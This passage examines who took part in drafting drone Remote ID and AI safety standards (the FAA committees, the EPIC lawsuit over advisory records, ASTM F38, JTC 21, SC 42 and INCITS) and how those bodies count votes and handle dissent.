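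The committee's working conditions also favoured organisations with money and staff. Members paid all their own costs, and the FAA expected to spend only about $2,500 in total. The report was due on 30 September 2017, less than five months after the charter took effect. Meetings were closed to the public, and outsiders needed advance approval from both co-chairs to attend. The charter promised public access to the committee's records, for a fee, at an FAA office in Washington, but the director of the drone office decided when to release them.

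### The Drone Advisory Committee and EPIC's lawsuit

The FAA could close those meetings because Congress had exempted aviation rulemaking committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). This law governs groups that advise federal agencies and include people from outside the federal government. A committee under FACA must have a membership "fairly balanced" in points of view, open its meetings to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its records available.

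FACA did apply to the Drone Advisory Committee, a separate group that advised the FAA on bringing drones into the national airspace until its charter expired in May 2018. Some organisations belonged to both committees. According to Moore's *Drone ID rule committee formed*, one was the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots.

The leading opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee* (Katsas, 2021), a federal appeals court case, describes how the advisory committee was organised. Senior executives from organisations with a stake in drone policy sat on the main committee. Under it, a subcommittee of specialists did the staff work, and three task groups studied government regulation of drones, access requirements and funding. The task groups drafted recommendations and sent them to the subcommittee or straight to the main committee,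 which debated them in public before passing a final set to the FAA. The subcommittee and task groups met in private and could not send recommendations to the FAA themselves.

The FAA was nevertheless involved at every level. Its designated official, at different times the agency's deputy or acting administrator, approved agendas and had to attend the meetings of the main committee and its subgroups. The official also had to be consulted on the choice of task group members and, according to the lawsuit, gave the groups their topics and deadlines.

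The lawsuit came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy organisation based in Washington. EPIC's complaint sorted the main committee's members by affiliation:

- 18 from companies or organisations that design, make, operate or manage drones
- nine from traditional aircraft operators, airports and associations of aviation professionals
- three public officials
- two university researchers

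By EPIC's count, drone interests held 18 of the committee's 32 seats, a much larger share than on the 2017 identification committee. EPIC found no member from a privacy, consumer safety or general public interest group. These figures come from a litigant, and the appeals court did not rule on whether the membership was balanced, because EPIC had sued over records.

In March 2018, EPIC asked for those records, including everything prepared for or by the advisory committee and its subgroups, and sued after receiving no reply. The district court held that the main committee's records were public, including any papers the subgroups had given it. The government then released what EPIC (2021) described as hundreds of pages. The court also held that FACA did not cover papers the subgroups had not given the main committee, such as meeting minutes and draft proposals. EPIC appealed the second ruling.

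On 30 April 2021 the appeals court ruled two to one against EPIC. FACA covers a group that an agency establishes or uses "in the interest of obtaining advice" for the agency, and the judges disagreed about how to apply those words to a group that advises another committee.

Writing for the majority, Katsas reasoned that a subgroup must itself meet the definition. One that advises only its parent committee does not, because the agency gets its advice from the parent. Government-wide regulations on advisory committees contain a similar rule, and the court had treated task forces the same way in a 1983 case about a presidential survey of government costs. An exception applies when the parent committee merely rubber-stamps its subgroups' work. Katsas found that the published minutes ruled this out, because the Drone Advisory Committee had told task groups to adjust or reconsider proposals and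 had voted to amend one recommendation. Katsas also argued on practical grounds that if FACA covered every subgroup an agency hoped to benefit from, each small task group would need its own charter, balanced membership and open meetings.

The majority also rejected EPIC's fallback argument that the subgroups' papers belonged to the main committee. FACA covers records made available to an advisory committee, or prepared for or by it, and a draft that never left a task group did not qualify.

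Judge Robert Wilkins agreed that a subgroup's records do not automatically belong to its parent, but dissented on whether these subgroups were advisory committees themselves. Wilkins pointed out that the statute refers to advice "for" an agency and does not mention delivering it directly. In a 1996 ruling, a court had asked whether the government intended advice for an agency's use. Wilkins thought the subgroups qualified because the FAA had created them and told them to develop recommendations on airspace policy. On this view, an agency that wanted private subgroups could still lawfully let an advisory committee create them free of government control, or limit them to staff work such as gathering information.

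Wilkins also argued that EPIC deserved a chance to prove that the main committee was a rubber stamp. He noted that the subcommittee's co-chair had looked forward to "giving actionable advice to the FAA", and said a judge should not choose between two plausible readings of the minutes at such an early stage. This was the weaker part of the dissent, because the minutes do show the main committee sending work back. His argument about the word "for" does not depend on the minutes.

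Under the ruling, if a task group had drafted a recommendation on privacy and then dropped it, EPIC could not get the draft or the minutes of that discussion. EPIC maintains that the committee consistently ignored privacy after identifying it as one of the public's main concerns. Outsiders can check that claim against the main committee's public record, but they cannot tell whether anybody raised privacy in the groups below it, or who argued against it. In June 2021 EPIC asked the full appeals court to reverse the decision, warning that it showed agencies how to avoid public scrutiny.

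This litigation is relevant because standards bodies, like the advisory committee, do much of their drafting in small groups and then show outsiders the result. The appeals court accepted that arrangement even under a statute meant to open such advice to public view. However, the litigation did not concern the text of Remote ID. The committee's task groups worked on other subjects, and its recommendations were not technical standards.

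### Participation in ASTM's committee F38

ASTM's drone committee, F38, was easier to join than either of the FAA's. Anyone could become a member, and an individual paid about US$75 a year while the committee was writing F3411. Non-members could also help task groups with drafting. *Drones Move Into the Mainstream*, an ASTM International magazine article about F38, lists members from industry, academia, professional societies and government agencies. It mentions no consumer or civil liberties organisations, though the fee is unlikely to have kept them out.

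Travel and time were a bigger burden. F38 met for three days at Virginia Tech in 2018, for the second year in a row, and people from the FAA, NASA and drone companies attended. Virginia Tech's *Drone integration moves forward, one industry standard at a time* reports that companies including DJI, Wing and WhiteFox demonstrated their technology there, and that three of the demonstrations were of Remote ID. Flying a working system in front of the committee was an obvious way for a company to show that its approach was practical, and critics who could explain what might go wrong with the system had nothing comparable to demonstrate.

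Mark Blanks defended these meetings, saying that the problems were hard and "it helps to have everyone in the same room". He chaired F38's subcommittee on flight operations, which was responsible for F3411. He also directed Virginia Tech's drone partnership, which runs an FAA-designated test site, so the subcommittee's chair came from a university, though one that worked closely with the industry.

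Gabriel Cox of Intel, who led the Remote ID work group, had voted in the FAA's 2017 committee. Philip Kenul, a retired admiral from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration who chaired F38 as a whole, had also voted in it. Several companies from that committee were also in the group the FAA picked in 2020 to work on Network Remote ID. Some of the people who had advised the agency on what identification should achieve therefore later led the work on how drones would do it. They brought useful knowledge, but an organisation that had been absent in 2017 would have joined a discussion that was already about a year old, among people who knew one another.

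A neighbouring work group was drafting a standard for drone traffic management, the systems service companies use to exchange flight plans and avoid conflicts between drones. Its co-chairs were Mike Glasgow of Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, and Amit Ganjoo, chief executive of ANRA Technologies, which sells traffic management software. Kenul told ASTM International that the two standards had developed in parallel and shared a component, the discovery and synchronisation service. Glasgow compared it to an intelligent phone book. A service company asks which others hold a certain type of data for an area, and the directory returns their internet addresses but does not hold the flight data itself.

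A shared directory let a company build one system for both Network Remote ID and traffic management, and exchange data with its competitors. It also gave companies planning to sell traffic management a commercial interest in how Network Remote ID worked. Anyone who wanted to limit what these companies learned about each flight would probably have had to follow both work groups, which would have doubled the demand on their time.

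ASTM International's contents page for the 2022 edition of F3411 shows an appendix listing the subcommittee's participants and contributors. This is a modest form of openness, because a list of names cannot show who proposed or opposed a clause.

### The ICAO panel and JARUS

ICAO's main drone group is the Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel, which dates from 2014. States and invited international organisations nominate its members. The organisations include federations of airlines, airline pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft manufacturers. Members take part as experts and are not supposed to represent whoever nominated them, though an expert who works for a national regulator will probably keep the regulator's position in mind. A drone company cannot nominate a member itself, but it can offer its staff as advisers to a member from its country or trade federation.

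ICAO sends proposed standards to its member states and to selected international organisations for comment. It does not ask the general public, so a flying club or a residents' association has to comment through its national aviation authority. Global federations can comment directly and may also have someone on the panel.

Experts from the regulators write JARUS's texts. Industry had no formal place until 2015, when JARUS added a Stakeholder Consultation Body through which manufacturers, operators and other aviation interests could contribute. JARUS has also put major drafts out for public consultation, including its method for assessing the risk of a drone operation. Individuals can comment on these drafts without belonging to any group, but the regulators decide what to do with the comments.

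Keeping companies out of the lead role does not guarantee that the public takes part. An aviation regulator, unlike a drone manufacturer, has a duty to people on the ground, which is a safeguard against crashes. But its staff specialize in flight safety, and in most countries a different authority handles data protection. Privacy specialists had no obvious seat at JARUS, ICAO or the FAA.

### The case for and against this make-up

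Defenders of these groups usually start with the need for technical knowledge. In 2017 nobody had agreed how a small drone should identify itself. The committee needed people who understood how much battery power a transmitter uses, how far a Bluetooth signal reaches and where mobile networks have coverage. Most people with this knowledge worked for drone, electronics and telecoms companies. Police officers knew what they needed to learn about a drone over a crowd. In a statement quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the FAA called the members "a diverse array of stakeholders" and praised their detailed technology evaluations and comprehensive list of law enforcement needs. Congress had also told the agency to convene industry.

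Another argument for including manufacturers, and in some ways a better one, is that they have to build whatever a standard requires. They can warn a committee early about a requirement that would make products too heavy or expensive, and they have less reason to resist a standard they helped to write. Blanks called industry standards "the fastest way forward" for a new technology in a field as heavily regulated as aviation. Glasgow similarly described the traffic management work as an example of industry, regulators and air navigation services working well together.

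These are good reasons to include engineers and police, but they do not explain why nobody on a list of 74 spoke for privacy. The FAA found room for a railway, a car maker and the Toy Association, so committee size was not the obstacle. Privacy also depends on design decisions, such as whether a drone sends a permanent serial number or a temporary identifier, who can link that identifier to a name, and how long a service company keeps a flight record. A privacy expert can influence these decisions more easily before the radio messages and databases exist.

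It is less clear what a privacy member would have changed. Remote ID affects at least two groups with different privacy interests. Pilots and their customers may want to reveal as little as possible about a flight. ASTM International recognised this in F3411, which is meant to remove anonymity while "preserving operational privacy" for pilots, businesses and customers. People on the ground may worry more about the drone's camera, which was the concern behind EPIC's lawsuit, and might want the drone to transmit more, including who is flying it and why. A member representing people on the ground could well have sided with the police against the hobbyists.

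The 2017 committee also had no member whose job was to represent people who live beneath delivery routes. The governors' association and the state aviation officials could speak for the public in general, and police departments answer to local governments, but each was there for other reasons. Many drone owners belonged to no club and likewise had no voice, except through the companies that sold them drones or the flying associations.

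Privacy groups may also have had reasons not to take part, and it is unclear whether any of them asked for a seat in 2017. Membership would have meant months of unpaid work, and an organisation with only a few lawyers might reasonably have preferred to wait for the proposed rule and comment on that. Joining ASTM's F38 committee would have cost such an organisation less than a plane ticket to one of its meetings. The FAA is more clearly responsible for who took part in its own committees than in ASTM's, because it wrote the selection criteria and chose the members. Participation in ASTM's committees depended more on who had the time.

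## Who takes part in setting AI safety standards

The FAA's 2017 committee on drone identification had 74 members, none of them a privacy organisation. JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU's AI Act, includes trade unions, consumer advocates and children's rights campaigners. But unlike the FAA, JTC 21 does not publish its members' names and employers, so outsiders have had to estimate how many of its experts work for companies. SC 42 gives campaign groups fewer rights than JTC 21 does. INCITS was still looking for people to work on its frontier AI standard in June 2026.

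### How people join JTC 21

Most people take part in JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Each body runs a "mirror committee" on AI, which agrees the country's position and nominates experts for JTC 21's working groups. An applicant joins the national body, pays its membership fee and asks for a place on the committee. National delegations cast the votes in JTC 21, so a mirror committee member can influence their country's vote as well as the drafting.

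This arrangement suits multinationals. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. A charity with one office can join only one. An anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, and later learning that "they all have the same line manager". Working groups look for general agreement and don't count votes, so colleagues who repeat one another can make their company's view look widely shared.

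European associations have a separate way in. EU law gives a special position to four bodies, known as Annex III organisations after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that sets the criteria for them:

- ANEC, for consumers
- the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for workers
- the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), for environmental groups
- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small firms

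EU-recognised groups representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment may join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report for a European Commission forum. In working groups they have the same rights as other experts. They can't vote on a draft, but they can file a formal opinion supporting or opposing it. Other organisations can become liaisons, as the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, has done.

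Fees are probably a smaller obstacle than time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating her side's feedback while taking part in meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work there and that at most five wrote any text. ASTM's drone committee also demanded a lot of time, but an individual could join for about US$75 a year without going through a national body.

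### Who attends JTC 21

JTC 21's full meetings have been growing. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports more than 160 participants, some of them online, at the May 2025 meeting in Stavanger. ETUC reports about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the Copenhagen meeting on 18–21 November 2025, plus observers from Japan and Canada. Participants in Copenhagen included ANEC, ETUC, SBS, the 5Rights Foundation, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit ForHumanity. Representatives of SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk, attended as members of national delegations.

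A list of organisations at a meeting doesn't show how many people each one sent. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the European Ombudsman, tried to count them. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had described online as participants, and checked other public material such as speaker profiles. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. They found 143 participants.

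| Affiliation | People | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the four groups that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which sent only one person. Nearly a quarter worked for US firms, which tended to send several. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, and Amazon had two. All four representatives of Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

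The sample has weaknesses, some of which Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges. It relies on what people say about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every claim. It may also over-represent consultants, who have good reason to advertise their committee work because they sell their expertise. Civil servants may have less reason to do so. The researchers, however, saw no reason to expect a bias towards any group.

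The sample was also incomplete, because the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200 and they included everyone in the sample, companies and consultancies could have supplied between 39% and 68% of them, depending on where the missing 57 people worked. The study shows that a few large companies had several experts taking part, but it doesn't establish an industry majority on its own.

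Some national mirror committees publish their membership, so the evidence about them is better. In France, companies held more than half the places and civil society held 4%. In Britain, whose standards body has stayed in the European system despite Brexit, two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. These figures matter more than the JTC 21 total because the mirror committees decide how each country votes.

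Some company employees also lead delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, not their employer's. But people in that role usually have time for the work, and colleagues listen to them before the committee agrees its position.

Microsoft hosted the February 2024 plenary at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission defended the Dublin meeting by saying that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Hosting a meeting seems unlikely to change the wording of a standard. A more serious concern is that several colleagues from the same organisation sit on several mirror committees.

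### The Commission's defence of an industry majority

Corporate Europe Observatory put its figures to the European Commission before publishing them. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that most participants still came from industry but called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It added that clearly more civil society experts, especially in law and fundamental rights, were taking part than in work on other safety laws.

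The European Commission expanded on this argument a year later in its reply to the Ombudsman. It said that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Both points are sound. A standard for logging what an AI system does is likely to be better if some of its authors have built such systems.

The argument is weaker for questions that engineering can't answer, such as how much bias is acceptable in a recruitment system. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubted that standards bodies should decide such questions at all, because they seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. More engineers would not solve either problem. The need for technical knowledge also doesn't explain why a consultant in JTC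 21 may keep a client's name secret.

The industry majority has not supplied enough technical knowledge either. ETUC reports that, at the Copenhagen meeting, Commission representatives blamed the long delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. ETUC also notes that the standard on datasets had no working draft yet and needed more contributions.

In March 2025, JTC 21's inclusiveness task group sent participants a questionnaire. By 2026, the European Commission was telling the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, though thirteen months earlier it had said that industry was the majority.

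Different categories are a more likely explanation for the discrepancy than a change in the committee, since only two months separate the first statement, in January, from the questionnaire, in March. A self-employed consultant could count as an independent in the questionnaire, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies. People from non-profits may also have been keener to answer a survey about inclusiveness. The Commission gave no response rate, and only participants can open the platform that holds the results. Until CEN and CENELEC publish them, it is safer to rely on the January statement, because the Commission had no reason to overstate industry's role.

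### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and openness. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

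The Commission replied that the standards bodies' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, this requirement would exclude anyone who works for a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of the expertise it needs.

That is a good argument against excluding people, but a poor one against the milder request that they say who pays them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. Under a code of conduct that the chair presents at the start of each meeting, participants must not reveal others' identities or affiliations when they use what they learned there. This rule can help people speak freely. JTC 21 could keep it and still publish a list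 of participants' employers, as ASTM does in the participants' list in the 2022 edition of its Remote ID standard.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, asking for a meeting. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in seeing finished harmonised standards, but had not said whether the same holds for agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open while they were still drafting.

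The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of maladministration on 25 November 2026. She wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to include more of civil society. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made suggestions.

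Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced that request publicly in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, so Corporate Europe Observatory gained no right to any document. It did get the Commission to explain in writing how it supervises JTC 21, in far more detail than in the short reply of January 2025.

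### National delegations and liaisons in SC 42

SC 42 also works through national delegations, but campaign groups have a weaker position there. The four Annex III organisations have no special status in ISO or IEC, so they must apply to each committee separately for liaison status, and the committee's national members vote on each application. ECOS reports that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. The rules set no deadline for putting an application to the vote, so an applicant can miss an important round of comments while it waits.

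A liaison organisation has no vote and can't file the formal opinion that an Annex III organisation can file in Europe. A 2024 ISO assessment, which ECOS cites, found that consumer interests made up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded in ISO's technical bodies. That figure covers every subject ISO works on, so the share in SC 42 could be higher or lower.

European groups can try to influence an international text through JTC 21 when that committee handles it jointly with SC 42. Their input often comes too late, because the countries in SC 42 have already agreed on most of the text. When the European and international votes run in parallel, an Annex III organisation may send comments during the enquiry but can't attend the ISO/IEC meeting where those comments are resolved. An objection can then fail because nobody is there to explain it.

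People who work on the text have more influence, and many of them work for companies. A CEN-CENELEC progress chart from late 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at the seven ISO/IEC standards on the chart that had a named editor and found that six of the editors worked for companies, two of them for Microsoft and one for IBM. An editor can't impose a clause on the other participants, but usually proposes the wording they react to.

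According to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), James Gealy of the safety non-profit SaferAI leads one of SC 42's newer projects, a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. Gealy, who tested spacecraft for Northrop Grumman and Airbus before joining SaferAI, also edits part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, on benchmarking and red teaming large language models. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

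A preliminary work item is a topic that a committee explores before its members vote on whether to approve a project. SC 42 could still decide against a standard on model safety, or narrow it. But this is the best time for people worried about frontier AI to get involved, because the scope is still open.

### China, the United States and lower-income countries

Each participating country has one vote in SC 42, whatever its size. China and the United States are both full participants, and both have influence beyond their votes. ANSI, the American member of ISO, runs the committee's secretariat, which circulates documents and organises ballots. In January 2025, SC 42's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, the Japanese firm Fujitsu and the American firm Nvidia.

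A company's home country is at best a rough guide to which country's position its staff will support. A Microsoft engineer in Dublin can sit on the Irish mirror committee and help decide how Ireland votes. Large American companies can therefore influence several national positions, even though the United States has one vote, and Huawei can do the same wherever it has offices. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that the European Commission left ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, out of the standards work for the AI Act because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. The same companies then joined JTC 21, though in smaller numbers than European firms.

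Lower-income countries have the same formal rights as richer ones but fewer people to exercise them. India, which the World Bank classes as a lower-middle-income country, hosted SC 42's full meeting in Delhi in April 2025. But India has a large software industry, so its experience is weak evidence about countries without one. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that cost and lack of expertise keep some groups away, including the Global South. The rule that turns inactive members into observers keeps the committee working, but it will tend to demote the countries with the fewest AI specialists.

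Who takes part could affect whether a safety standard works in practice. For example, a test of whether a language model refuses dangerous requests may work in English but fail in Swahili, and the people most likely to notice live where Swahili is spoken. A national body can raise such a problem in its comments late in the process, but only if someone in the country is reading the drafts.

### The INCITS project on frontier AI

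None of the ten subjects in the Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns frontier AI as such. INCITS, the American standards developer, has a project on the subject called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" (project 594202x). In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join the project.

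The INCITS framework addresses the distinct risks that the most advanced general-purpose AI systems may pose to public safety and security, including new cybersecurity and biological threats. It is meant to cover the whole risk management process. Limiting the scope to "unique" risks could leave out harms that frontier models share with ordinary AI, such as discrimination in hiring. ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards already address some of these harms, so the narrow scope may help INCITS finish sooner. It also gives labour and civil rights organisations less reason to take part.

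The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI companies, has been prominent from the start. ANSI quoted two people in the announcement. One was the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, who said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The other was Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs a company called CertientAI. ANSI also picked Meserole to moderate a session on the project at its July 2026 conference in Denver, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

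ANSI did not say who had proposed the project, so the Forum's prominence does not prove that it started it. The Forum's member companies have an obvious interest in the result. An INCITS standard would be natural to cite in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and companies that helped write it would find it easier to follow. The companies also know more than anyone else about how their models behave. ASTM's committee depended on drone manufacturers because they had the same kind of knowledge about their drones.

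ANSI's accreditation rules offer some protection against a closed group. They require a developer such as INCITS to admit anyone whom a standard directly and materially affects, and they prohibit undue financial barriers. A fee that is trivial for Microsoft could exclude a small non-profit, so whether a fee is "undue" depends on the applicant. The June announcement gave a contact address for volunteers but did not mention a fee or a timetable.

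At that point INCITS was still recruiting. The history of Remote ID suggests that this is a good time to join, since the people who took part early, in the FAA's 2017 committee, went on to lead the work at ASTM. A safety organisation that waits for a public draft will probably be commenting on a structure others have already agreed.

### EU money and the inclusiveness task group

The EU pays the four Annex III organisations to take part in standards work. The European Commission gives the following yearly averages, which cover all subjects and not just AI:

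| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

That totals about €4.2 million a year, for work on everything from toys to building materials. A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 concluded that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers it often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant can pay for all of an organisation's current work and still be too small for the work it would like to do. Separate EU grants support individual experts and help recruit people from universities, small firms and societal groups.

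The money has enabled these organisations to attend meetings and hold some senior positions. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. SBS leads Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026, therefore came from a group led by a small-business representative.

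ETUC and SBS also started JTC 21's inclusiveness task group in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs it, and someone from ANEC later became co-chair. The group ran the survey of participants and then proposed measures to make JTC 21 more inclusive. It also publishes a free newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC reported on it. In April 2025 the group held an online workshop with the AI Standards Hub, where the editors of the risk management standard explained the standard's structure to invited civil society groups from around the world.

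A newsletter and a workshop help outsiders understand the work, but they do not change how a country votes. ANEC's AI task force is aimed more directly at that problem. ANEC set it up in February 2025 with money from a charitable fund, the European AI & Society Fund, and its members are nine consumer specialists from eight countries. According to ETUC, the task force prepares them to become active in their national mirror committees. One more person could make a difference on a committee where five people do the writing, though the nine specialists will not outnumber the companies.

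### Whether wider participation changed any text

Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in JTC 21's drafts. They may be right, but the study does not name any clause they added or removed. Dornier was more cautious, saying that there was more participation in AI than in other fields but that it would only become clear after the votes whether this would have an impact.

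The best-documented dispute concerned ISO/IEC 42001. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, American participants and large technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also the editor for this item in JTC 21. Others objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed that the two did not fit well. The committee eventually decided to go through the text line by line, keep what suited the Act and depart from it elsewhere. The argument delayed the work by more than a year.

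The definition of risk caused a similar dispute. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO wording, a company could weigh a danger to people's rights against an opportunity for profit. The anonymous expert said nobody had challenged this in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21.

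The companies that wanted the international text lost on both points, but wider participation may not have been the reason. The Commission had also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, and a standard that ignored its view would probably not have gained legal effect. Without the AI Act to support their arguments, consumer and worker organisations might well have failed, as the silence in SC 42 suggests.

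The risk management standard will be a better test of what a non-profit can do. Gealy of SaferAI is one of its editors, and the working group has a small-business convenor. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments. The group had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The catalogue could matter a good deal to campaigners, because a company told only to look for "risks" may overlook one that a list would have included. ETUC does not say who wrote the contributions, so this is not evidence of a defeat for civil society in particular, but it does show that material participants have already supplied can be postponed to save time.

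Public officials have had the clearest effect on a draft. In 2025 the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed for it to become a harmonised standard. The drafting team responded with what ETUC calls "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". The Commission has since said it will assess the draft of each standard it requested before that draft goes to public enquiry, so the public will be commenting on drafts that officials have already influenced.

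Hennessy and Mügge describe the Commission's involvement as exceptional, especially on fundamental rights, and warn that it could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. Companies may lose interest in a consensus process if officials settle the difficult points. Consumer groups and trade unions, however, may need fewer resources to change a standard by persuading the Commission than by sending experts to every meeting.

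## How votes are counted and dissent is handled

Standards bodies differ in who gets a vote. At ASTM, each company or other distinct interest has one official vote, however many people it sends. At ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies vote. The FAA's 2017 committee on drone identification polled its members individually, but the result was not binding. The rules for how a committee must handle objections that the majority rejects also matter to an organisation that expects to lose most votes.

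### Voting rules at five bodies

The table gives the rules for approving a finished draft. The ASTM figures come from ASTM International's *Regulations Governing ASTM Technical Committees* (2023), and the training slides in its *Balloting and Handling Negative Votes* (2026) have the same thresholds. The European figures come from the January 2026 edition of CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026).

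| Body | Who votes | Minimum turnout | Needed for approval | Negative votes | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM | Each voting interest, once | 60% of official voters | Two-thirds in the subcommittee, then 90% in the main committee | Need written reasons; two-thirds must agree to set each one aside | To ASTM's Committee on Standards, on procedure |
| ISO/IEC | National bodies | None, but participating members must vote | Two-thirds of participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Count only with technical reasons | By national bodies, through successive levels |
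| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | None in the voting rules | CEN: 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the voters' population. CENELEC: a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes | Need a justification; comments wait for the next review | Under separate rules; an appeal can hold up approval |
| INCITS | Members, grouped by interest | Set by INCITS | Set by INCITS under ANSI's requirements | INCITS must try to resolve them and show voters any that remain | To INCITS, then to ANSI |
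| ICAO Council | 36 elected states | None separately, since absence counts against | Two-thirds of the whole Council | States can disapprove afterwards or file a difference | None for companies or the public |

Abstentions do not count at ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC. If all 45 participating members of SC 42 voted on a draft, 30 would have to approve it, and 12 negative votes would defeat it if no other country voted.

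Only national bodies can appeal at ISO and IEC, so a charity that loses an argument in SC 42 needs a national body to appeal for it, just as it needed one to vote for it. Under the 2023 ISO/IEC rules for SC 42's parent committee, national bodies could appeal against a technical committee's decision and then against a decision of the technical management board. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a letter to national bodies, announced that one common rulebook would replace those rules on 5 October 2026.

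After the ICAO Council adopts a standard, member states can still reject it. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the standard takes effect unless a majority of them, now 97 of 193, register their disapproval, normally within three months, so states that do nothing are in effect agreeing.

Liaison organisations usually comment without voting, but CEN and CENELEC committees must record any sustained opposition from a partner organisation, such as a consumer or small-business association. The recorded objection does not change the vote count, though national bodies that read it before voting may change their minds. They do not have to reply to it.

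### ASTM's interest categories

ASTM sorts members of a committee into four interest categories when the committee writes standards for products or services that are offered for sale:

- **Producers** make or sell what the committee covers.
- **Users** buy or use it for their work, and could not also count as producers.
- **Consumers** use it for personal purposes or represent people who do.
- **General interest** members fit none of the other categories, and include many academics and officials.

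A committee may not put a standard to a vote until it is balanced, meaning that its voting users, consumers and general interest members together are at least as numerous as its voting producers. According to ASTM International's *Committee Balance and Voting Requirements*, some committees keep a waiting list of producers. Producers on the list can take part and cast ballots, but ASTM does not count their votes.

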